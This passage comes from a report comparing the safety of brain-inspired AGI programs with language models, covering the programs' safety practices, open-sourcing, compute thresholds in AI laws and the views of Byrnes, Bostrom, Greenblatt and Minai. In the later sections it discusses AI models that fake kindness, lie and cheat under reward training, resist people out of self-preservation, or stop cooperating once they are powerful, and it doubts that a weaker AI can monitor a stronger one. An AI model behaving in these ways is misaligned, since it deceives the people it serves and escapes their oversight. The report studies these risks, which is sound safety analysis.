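| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The active share drops from 29% in the first column to 25% in the last because the later search was wider. On the fuller 2017 list, the active share was 23%. The difference between companies and universities was also small by 2020. Among purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate, compared with 5 of 13 purely academic ones (38%), and the gap would have closed if one more of those 13 had been active or moderate.

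Projects needed to do little to count as active. Leabra, a brain-modeling project at the University of California, Davis, qualified because of a 2017 paper with "some initial ideas" for making brain-like AGI safer. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo qualified partly because it argued that building the first AGI in a human-like form was relatively safe. That is a reason to build such a machine, and a project can give that reason without doing any safety work.

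Vicarious, the company George co-founded, moved from moderate to active between the surveys. It discussed safety at length on its website and promised to "address many safety issues as we develop our products." That promise sounds a lot like George's later view that people can deal with problems as they come up, so even a program that planned to postpone most of its safety work could count as active.

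Fitzgerald and colleagues classed Numenta's project as dismissive, citing Hawkins's 2015 statement that he didn't see machine intelligence "posing any threat to humanity." They found too little information to classify the China Brain Project or the Human Brain Project, a European consortium with about 140 participating institutions. They used only public information and searched mainly in English, so they may have missed safety work at some of the 38 projects they classed as unspecified.

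### What the current programs have in place

The next table covers more specific questions about active programs and includes DeepMind for comparison. "None found" means that a limited search of public material found nothing, so a program may still have work that it keeps private or has described elsewhere.

| Program | Named safety staff | Safety framework | Safety research | Outside evaluators | Contact with alignment researchers |
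|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Brains Project | None found | None found | None found | None found | Public forum, invites comments |
| Astera | Byrnes, as a research fellow | General commitments, no thresholds | Byrnes, Simplex | None found | Funds Byrnes and Simplex |
| AMI Labs | None found | None found | LeCun's guardrail proposals | None found | None found |
| VERSES | None found | None found | Papers on explainability | None found | None found |
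| Conscium | None found | Principles for consciousness research, co-written by Lappas | Work on conscious AI | None found | None found |
| Zeng's institutions | Zeng himself | General principles, no thresholds | Papers on altruism and co-alignment | None found | International panels and statements |
| DeepMind | Dedicated team | Frontier Safety Framework | Many papers, including MONA | UK AI Security Institute and others | Joint research |

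The gaps are not all equally serious. Tech Jobs for Good, a job board, lists the Thousand Brains Project as having between 10 and 24 employees. In a team of 15, one full-time safety researcher would be about 7% of the staff. Outside evaluators would also have little to do, because the project's system recognizes objects such as mugs and can't do much harm.

Like Astera, the Thousand Brains Project seems to have published no rule stating which new abilities would make it reconsider releasing its code, or who would decide. Even a small team could write one. It might take a week, and it would be easier to do before anyone had a product to protect.

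The gaps are more serious for AMI Labs, which advertises the systems it hopes to sell as safe. A hospital that bought one of its robots would need to know what the guardrails were and who had tested them. VERSES has done more to show how its agents make decisions, but a customer would want an outsider to check that too.

Conscium sells a service for testing other companies' AI agents, but the principles that Lappas helped write mostly concern the risk that a conscious machine might suffer, rather than that it might escape human control. A company that followed them carefully could still need someone else to test its agents.

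### DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind started from neuroscience and built a safety team. Shane Legg, one of its founders, worried about the dangers of very intelligent machines before the company existed. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted DeepMind as active on safety because it was working with OpenAI on long-term safety.

That collaboration produced a 2017 method for learning a reward function from human choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to what she wants. A neural network learns to predict her choices, and the agent trains with those predictions as its reward. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to describe in code. Developers later used the same idea to train language models. The method doesn't solve the problem Byrnes raises about LeCun's design, because an agent could learn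 to do things that only look good in the clips.

DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It describes dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack, and what the company should do as a model approaches them. This gives outsiders a more definite standard to hold the company to than a general promise to weigh the risks of a release, though DeepMind wrote the framework and can change it.

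DeepMind's safety work is hard to credit to neuroscience. One of its founders was already worried about the risks of AI, and the company had plenty of money after Google bought it in 2014. The comparison method works on any system that learns from reward, whether or not it resembles a brain. DeepMind's main models are now the kind of large neural networks that George and LeCun doubt will lead to AGI. Its record is therefore good evidence that a company inspired by the brain can support a safety team, though it is only weak evidence about how to make a brain-like machine safe.

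Working near a safety team doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, either. George was still at DeepMind when he argued for something close to waiting.

### Zeng's institutions in Beijing

Yi Zeng is unusual in leading both brain-inspired research and organizations that work on AI safety. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he worked, as unspecified on safety. They found only intellectual goals on the center's website. They also recorded a military connection, because the center's researchers had co-written a paper with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

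But Zeng had already helped write the Beijing AI Principles, a 2019 statement that called on developers to control risks and avoid a harmful race. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a different organization, published them. A survey that classifies projects can easily miss safety work that a project's researchers do elsewhere.

Zeng has since founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and become head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In 2023, he spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI and joined a UN advisory body on the subject. He also signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

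Unlike Byrnes at Astera, Zeng can decide what his own group builds, and the group's experiments on altruism suggest that his concerns shape its research. The drawback is that he is responsible for both the research and much of the thinking about its risks. There is no public sign of an outside evaluator who could tell him an experiment should stop.

### The Thousand Brains Project's case for openness

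Openness is the only safety policy the Thousand Brains Project has explained in detail. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 33 of the 72 projects published code in 2020, but few programs have defended doing so as carefully as Viviane Clay did in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a discussion on the Thousand Brains forum.

Clay conceded that a powerful technology could do harm, but she thought it unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organization to keep control of it, because people who wanted to misuse it would find a way. She preferred to let everyone study it, so that more people could find its faults and work on defenses. The project releases its code and training data, which lets outsiders reproduce its results. It also publishes recordings of its research meetings long before the ideas in them work, partly to give policymakers a head start.

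Her other main concern was that a few companies might control the technology. Monty doesn't need enormous amounts of money or computing power, so a small group can run it. The project also plans to keep filing patents under Numenta's pledge not to assert them. These patents can serve as a defense, because if the project didn't patent an idea, another company might try to patent it and then sue the people using it.

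A forum member called ash replied that developers had been making this argument for years. Open face recognition software and language models had mostly benefited the organizations that already had the most resources, ash wrote, and open tools for faking voices had helped criminals. Robots could make this worse, because hardly anyone can rent a production line the way they can rent a powerful server for a few hours. Free robot-control software would therefore be worth most to the companies that could build a million robots.

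Clay accepted that many uses would need hardware that most people can't get, and that openness wouldn't solve every problem. She still thought somebody would build intelligent machines, because the brain already provides a blueprint. She also said there was time to adapt, because Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job. This is close to George's argument for waiting, and both depend on the hope that there will be a long warning.

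Another member suggested that the project could guide its users without controlling them. He had co-founded a video game modification, and more than a hundred online communities ran their own versions of it. When some of their changes made the game worse for players, he released corrections together with new features, and most communities accepted the corrections to get the features. Ash called the comparison "deeply unserious" given the stakes, and argued that competing companies would ignore any guardrails the community agreed on.

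The game's developer chose a license that requires anyone who runs a changed version for others to publish the changes. The Thousand Brains Project uses the MIT license, which lets a company build a product from the public code without publishing its changes. Outsiders could inspect Monty but not the product, so they would lose much of the transparency Clay values in the systems most likely to matter. A stricter license would help with companies that obey the law, though it might discourage them from using Monty.

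Ash also proposed a compromise in which researchers could develop models for sensitive uses, publish evidence that they worked, and withhold the models until somebody else started to profit from a similar one. The threat of a free competitor might discourage companies from investing. This seems optimistic, since a company could make a lot of money before the free version appeared, and the published evidence would show that the idea was worth copying.

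Clay's case is convincing for Monty as it is now. More people can find its errors, and it contains little that a criminal could use. But her argument that defenders will benefit from access assumes that defending is about as easy as attacking, and how true that is varies a great deal. Programmers can fix a software bug for everyone once they know about it, but there may be no cheap defense against a swarm of armed drones. The Human Brain Project raised a similar concern, that armed forces might use open code to cause harm.

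Clay answered a critic, ash, in detail, which is more than most programs have done in public. She also said she hoped for more input from safety researchers as Monty improved. The criticism didn't change the policy, but ash hadn't asked for that. Ash objected to the project's long-term goals but agreed that no extra precautions were needed yet.

### Which laws apply

The newest AI laws determine which developers they cover mostly by size. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. All three count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

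| Law | Training operations | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ | Any |
| SB 53, full duties | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than about 10²³ | Any |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | Any |

Under both American laws, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A smaller company that trained a model above California's compute threshold would still have to report incidents and publish some information about the model. In Europe, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. Europe's lower threshold of 10²³ operations comes from official guidance, which also considers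 whether a model can produce language, or images or video from text. A system that only plans a robot's movements might therefore not count as general-purpose even if its training passed that threshold.

DeepMind is part of Google, so it is well above the revenue threshold, and its largest models are the kind these laws were written for. The other programs almost certainly fall below the American thresholds. The Gates Foundation gave Numenta $2.7 million to develop software based on Hawkins's theory, according to Semafor's *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*. That is about half of 1% of the $500 million revenue threshold. Astera has far more money, but even if its average budget of $100 million a year counted as revenue, it would be only a fifth of the threshold.

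Money also limits how much computing a program can do. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, more than Astera's average annual budget. At the same rates, reaching Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which Astera could afford.

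Zeng's institutions are subject to Chinese law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt research that stays inside an institution. The EU AI Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

### If brain-like methods need little computing power

Compute thresholds work reasonably well for language models because the most capable ones have usually taken the most computation to train. A more efficient method would break this link. For example, if an ordinary model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to reach some dangerous ability, a brain-like method might reach it with fewer.

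- With a tenth as much computing, it would use 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the American thresholds but above Europe's threshold for systemic risk.
- With a hundredth as much, it would use 3 × 10²⁴ and be below that threshold too.
- With a ten-thousandth as much, it would use 3 × 10²² and be below every threshold in the table.

By a common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a machine that learned at that pace until it was 20 would use about 6.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of the American threshold and about 6% of Europe's threshold for systemic risk. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the machine would be above Europe's threshold but still below the American one, and at 10¹⁸ it would be above both.

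These laws might therefore not cover a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, which Hawkins, George and Byrnes all think is possible. Nobody has built one, and Monty's low computing needs are only weak evidence that anyone will soon, because recognizing household objects is a much easier task. If a machine never stopped learning, regulators would also have to decide which of its operations counted as training.

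Other laws don't depend on the size of a model. A company that sells a robot has to follow product safety rules, and the EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that serves as a safety component in certain machines or medical devices. These rules are likely to matter more to AMI Labs than the compute thresholds. If a manufacturer put Monty in a hospital robot, the manufacturer would bear most of the duties, rather than the people who wrote the code. This matches Hawkins's view that responsibility for goals belongs to whoever applies the technology. But these rules mostly apply once someone sells or uses a product, and would do little about an experimental machine that escaped from a laboratory.

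Regulators can adjust the thresholds to some extent. The European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk because of its capabilities, and California's technology department has to review that state's definitions every year. But either would first have to learn that a small system had become dangerous. A program below the thresholds doesn't have to tell them, so they would probably depend on what its staff chose to publish.

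## Whether brain-like AI would be safer than language models

Laws that don't cover small brain-like systems would do little harm if those systems were safer than language models. People who have compared the two disagree about which is safer, partly because they mean different things by "brain-like".

### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom made one of the best-known early comparisons in *Superintelligence*, years before language models became capable. He considered three kinds of machine. A whole brain emulation copies a particular brain in such detail that its builders don't need to understand how it thinks. Synthetic AI takes little from the brain's design. Builders of neuromorphic AI copy the parts of that design they understand and invent the rest.

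Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI might be less safe than either brain emulation or synthetic AI. An emulation would at least start with a person's motives, and people would have some idea of how it was likely to behave. The builders of a synthetic AI might be able to design its goals using a theory they understood. A neuromorphic AI would be a half-understood copy of the brain. It might learn as well as a person without wanting what people want, and its design might be too messy for anyone to give it other goals reliably.

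He therefore worried that a push for emulation could backfire by producing neuromorphic AI first. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with an emulation, 30% with synthetic AI and 50% with neuromorphic AI. If the push has a 1 in 4 chance of producing an emulation and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the overall chance is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%. On these invented numbers, aiming for synthetic AI would be safer than aiming for an emulation, even though an emulation would be the safest of the three.

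Language models don't fit neatly into this ranking. Nobody designed their goals from a theory, and their inner workings are at least as messy as those Bostrom feared. But they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up human ways of behaving without copying the brain. Byrnes thinks this makes them safer than a brain-like AGI would be.

### Imitation and reward

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes asks where an AI gets its abilities. Training a language model turns the behavior it observes directly into behavior it produces. For example, when the next word in a training document is "sorry", the model becomes more likely to write "sorry" in a similar place.

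Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in people. Someone who sees a man waiting in line may learn that people who wait there get ice cream, but she will join the line only if she wants ice cream. People do imitate one another, but he thinks they do it because they want to. A person may try skateboarding because someone she admires has taken it up, but she becomes less likely to try it if someone she despises does.

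He thinks this wish to fit in comes from innate social rewards. A brain-like AGI without them could still learn a great deal about people by watching them, but it would use that knowledge for its own ends, with no wish to fit in.

On this account, language models are fairly easy to instruct because they have already learned so much good behavior from human writing. Suppose that at first a model is kind in 60% of conversations and would stay kind if circumstances changed. In another 3% it is kind but would turn on the user if that benefited it, and in the remaining 37% it is rude or incoherent. Developers then reward kind behavior, which gets rid of the 37%. They can't tell lasting kindness from conditional kindness, so both grow in proportion, to about 95% and 5%, and the model ends up mostly good because lasting kindness was far more common to begin with.

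A brain-like AGI wouldn't start with such a mixture. Its reward function would have to shape all of its behavior from scratch, and a reward for seeming kind would encourage pretense at least as much as real concern. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes extends the warning to any AGI that chooses its actions mainly by learning from reward or by searching for the best plan, which would include LeCun's design. He compares such projects to space travel, which is also terrifying but can be worth doing once people understand how it might kill them. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but he doesn't want anyone to make these systems more powerful before someone finds it.

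Some people reply that even a callous machine would behave well, because laws and markets would make it in the machine's interest to cooperate. Byrnes agrees that it would at first. But people choosing a housemate care whether the housemate's kindness is genuine, because the housemate may one day benefit from cheating them. Likewise, machines that became capable enough to run the world by themselves would no longer need to cooperate with people.

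### How much of a language model is imitation

Developers also train language models with rewards, so the comparison depends on how much of the models' ability comes from imitation. Byrnes illustrates this with rough numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Training on text might raise this to 0.1%, and training with rewards might then raise it to 30%. The first increase amounts to about 156 doublings of the probability, and the second to about 8.

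As more evidence, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) points out that language models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language, although rewards for correct answers do little to encourage this. He also cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues (2025), in which models without this reward training could generally solve the same problems as models with it if they had perhaps a thousand tries.

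*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, reports the opposite, that reward training let models solve problems the original models never solved. Byrnes suspects that the original models could already do each step. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 10²⁰ tries. If reward training raises the 10% to 95%, the model will solve it about 36% of the time. Byrnes reasonably says that such a model hasn't learned a new method. But its success rate has still risen from almost zero to about a third, which is an enormous change for anyone worried about what the model can do.

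One of his readers made a better objection, arguing that the amount a model learns from each kind of training doesn't show how much that training matters. Most of what a model learns from text is facts, such as that Paris is in France or which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Its goals and habits of reasoning might be a very small part of what it learns, and training with rewards could change them a great deal. The reader thought the result could be anything from a keen, human-like assistant with some ruthless habits to a ruthless machine with a few human ones.

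Byrnes called this a very reasonable view, but replied that goals also come partly from text, since a model that has read enough will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat. He also finds it a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of reward training already makes models cheat. His argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why language models have been fairly easy to instruct than as a reason to expect that they will stay that way.

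### A sudden arrival

Byrnes's guess that people would get at most two years of warning is based partly on the same contrast. Language models were useful early because they could draw on what people already knew. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, and if it could reach human level that way, it could keep improving. He guesses that going from the first impressive system to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, which would let tens of thousands of groups train one.

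Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects a slower transition. He argues that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will run a less efficient version of the same method on a huge cluster of computers. He expects that cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year earlier, which would be hard to miss. He also thinks the range of human ability is wide. Judging from Go programs, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

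That estimate is reassuring only if the first human-level system needs a lot of computing. If it took a week on one graphics card, 300 times as much computing would mean 300 cards for a week, which would cost about $100,000 at $2 an hour per card. If it needed the world's largest data center, nobody could quickly find 300 more. Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree mainly about how efficient the new method will be when it first does something useful.

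Another reader argued that engineers should see gradual progress because evolution improves a brain in small steps and keeps only those that help. If the brain's method has, say, 20 important parts, the reader reasoned, each must have been useful before the next one appeared. Someone else replied that steam engines also developed step by step, but a copy of a modern one, built piece by piece, may not run until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that a few of the brain's parts might well produce something, but that language models could already do the same things better.

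Greenblatt expects developers to combine a brain-like method with imitation of human text, because this would bring useful results sooner. That would make progress more gradual, and it might also preserve some of the protection that Byrnes attributes to imitation. Byrnes doubts the combination would work. He imagines a device that makes Alice say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. Alice would do better to say "huh?" when she doesn't understand Bob, and Byrnes thinks the device would get in the way of her learning. But developers could use imitation to give a system a good start and then let it learn for itself, and Byrnes hasn't shown that this would fail.

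Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether safety methods developed for language models would carry over. Greenblatt thinks many would, including training with human feedback, interpretability and controls on what a model can do. Byrnes is especially doubtful about having a weaker, trusted AI check the work of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company. The checker can't judge one decision in isolation, because that decision depends on everything the stronger AI learned in that time. The checker would have to learn the same things, and Byrnes worries that doing so might change the checker's own goals.

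### What the agents of 2026 change

Byrnes's warning about brain-like AGI matters less if language models turn out to be enough to reach AGI, but he doubts they ever will be. His example of what AGI could do is found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. By late 2026, language-model agents had proved open mathematical conjectures and were writing most of the code at the leading AI labs.

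In February 2026, Byrnes discussed the coding agents with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. Byrnes said he had never made a firm prediction, but he supposed he was surprised by how much language models could do. He no longer says that they will plateau, since a chess engine can keep getting better at chess without getting better at anything else. He still expects language models to struggle with work unlike anything in their training data. Shapira answered that novelty no longer seemed to be much of a barrier, because people can decide in hindsight that anything a model has done wasn't really novel.

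In the comments on his July post, Byrnes wrote that a language model would count against his view if it built up a large new field of mathematics by itself. That would be harder to explain away than a proof from a language model, which mathematicians can usually understand with concepts they already have. Number theory, by contrast, grew over 200 years into a body of ideas that would baffle a beginner. The comparison is with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and went past centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to three days. The test is fair but very demanding, since hardly any human mathematician could pass it alone.

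Mathematics and programming are also where he would expect language models to do best, because they offer plenty of human work to imitate and answers that a computer can check, while running a company offers less of both. The results of 2026 therefore make it less likely that AGI needs a different algorithm, but they don't rule it out.

In 2025, some people argued that if a much better learning algorithm existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes conceded that this is usually true of very profitable ideas, but pointed out that people could have put wheels on suitcases many years before they did. He also predicted that language models would help to find the next kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. That prediction is harder to believe now that language-model agents have proved open conjectures. If a language model invented a brain-like algorithm, the model's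 good behavior wouldn't make the new AI safe.

The agents' behavior supports both sides of Byrnes's argument. Shapira had expected a capable agent to be hard to control, and he was struck that his coding agent did what he asked and then waited for the next instruction. But Byrnes also cites heavy users who found that newer models, with more reward training, lied and cheated more than older ones. He thinks that if labs ever reach AGI with language models, they will probably do it by relying much more on rewards and letting the models keep learning after release. Those changes would remove most of what he thinks makes language models safer. The safety gap between brain-like AGI and language models could then be much smaller than it is today.

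Byrnes put the chance of catastrophe at 90% when Shapira pressed him for a number. He added that he has a hard time imagining things going well, and that this partly reflects him and not just the world.

### The case for the brain

Mineault and colleagues start from the fact that people are intelligent and can usually live together, which also gives Byrnes some hope. They add that people cope well with new situations, explore safely and understand what others mean by vague requests. People are also the only known example of general intelligence. If these abilities come from the way the brain works, engineers might be able to transfer some of them to AI. The table lists their eight proposals.

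| Proposal | What it is meant to improve |
|---|---|
| Model the senses and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness |
| Simulate a brain and body from recordings of activity and behavior | Likeness to a whole mind |
| Simulate neurons and their wiring in physical detail | Likeness to a whole mind |
| Scale up existing models of human reasoning | Likeness to a whole mind, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness |
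| Train AI on a sequence of challenges like those of evolution | Specification |
| Infer the brain's reward functions | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Assurance |

The proposal about the senses is among the most concrete. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no person would notice, and an image-recognition system will confidently label it a microwave. Making AI resist such tricks takes a lot of computing. Even on tests with small, simple images, the best systems took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and they still did worse than people.

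Mineault and colleagues suggest recording thousands of neurons in an animal's visual system while it looks at pictures, and training a network to predict their activity. Researchers could then study this "digital twin" to learn what makes the animal's vision reliable, and build the same property into AI.

Vision that is harder to fool could prevent accidents, such as a crash caused by a car mistaking a sticker for a road sign. It would do little about a machine with bad goals, and such a machine would be harder to stop if nobody could fool its cameras.

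The survey describes several difficulties. Many of the proposals are at an early stage, and detailed simulations of a whole brain are probably many years away. Researchers have studied the primary visual cortex for more than 70 years, yet two of them estimated that nobody knew what 85% of it was doing. It is also hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, so someone who copies only the general method might leave out a crucial detail. Even a faithful copy could turn out differently from the original, as identical twins often do. Mineault and colleagues accept that some ways of copying the brain could increase the risk.

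### Settling for good behavior most of the time

The engineer Ali Minai thinks several of these proposals are too ambitious for now, but he likes the idea behind them. He argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that perfect alignment is impossible for any machine with general intelligence. A robot waiter or nursing home carer would constantly face situations nobody had planned for, so it would need to be independent, creative and able to keep learning. Those same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Minai proposes aiming instead for behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

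He believes that making machines more like animals would help people understand them. People can guess why a bee stings or a bird flies away because people also fight back and run from danger. A machine with a completely different body and mind might be impossible to understand. He would also teach machines values in stages from the start, as parents teach a toddler not to throw tantrums long before she can do serious damage.

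Minai and Byrnes disagree almost completely about language models. Minai compares making a language model safe to civilizing an adult raised by wolves, because developers start only after the model has learned an enormous amount. He expects its harmful tendencies to remain under a thin layer of good behavior. Byrnes thinks most of the good behavior comes from the text the model was trained on. Users can trick models into ignoring their rules, which is some evidence for Minai's view. But the text from which a model learns how to be cruel also shows how people comfort one another, which a person couldn't learn from wolves.

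Teaching values early may not be enough either. Byrnes mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and accidentally made them better at faking it. If he is right, a good upbringing works on most children because they already want to please the people around them. Minai says machines should have innate traits that make them easier to align, but he does not specify which ones.

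His own list of what an intelligent agent needs makes this choice harder because it includes a drive for self-preservation, from which he thinks the urge to dominate can develop. Hawkins would leave both out. A machine that fears for its life might be easier for people to understand, but it would also have an extra reason to resist them.

"Almost always acceptable" could also allow a great deal of harm, because Minai expects millions or even billions of independent machines and doesn't set a limit on how bad the exceptions can be. If a million machines each made 1,000 decisions a day, and one decision in a million was unacceptable, there would be 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day. People could tolerate that if the machines were just being rude to customers, but not if even a few of the decisions could kill thousands of people.

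### Which part of the brain to copy

Much of this disagreement comes from which parts of the brain each person wants to copy. Hawkins and George mainly want to copy the part that builds a model of the world. Byrnes fears an AI built this way because it would learn as people do without caring about anyone. None of the eight proposals from Mineault and colleagues is simply to build a powerful artificial cortex and decide on its goals later.

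Copying the brain's motives is a different project, and Byrnes is close to Mineault and colleagues on it. Their proposal to infer the brain's reward functions overlaps with his work on social instincts, and their chapter on it has a section about brain-like AGI safety. The two sides could agree on this research while disagreeing about whether brain-like AI in general is a good idea.

Training AI on brain data resembles training a language model in one respect, because a simulation that learned to reproduce recordings of a person's brain activity and behavior would be imitating that person. This makes it closer to a language model than to the machine Byrnes fears. By Byrnes's reasoning, it should pick up some of the person's kindness, as a language model picks up kindness from text. It could also pick up the person's prejudices and temper, and further training with rewards might weaken what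 it had learned by imitation.

The kindness of most people is therefore a better reason to expect kind AI from some of these projects than from others. Monty copies part of how people learn but none of what makes them care about one another, so human kindness gives little reason to expect a much more capable version to be kind.
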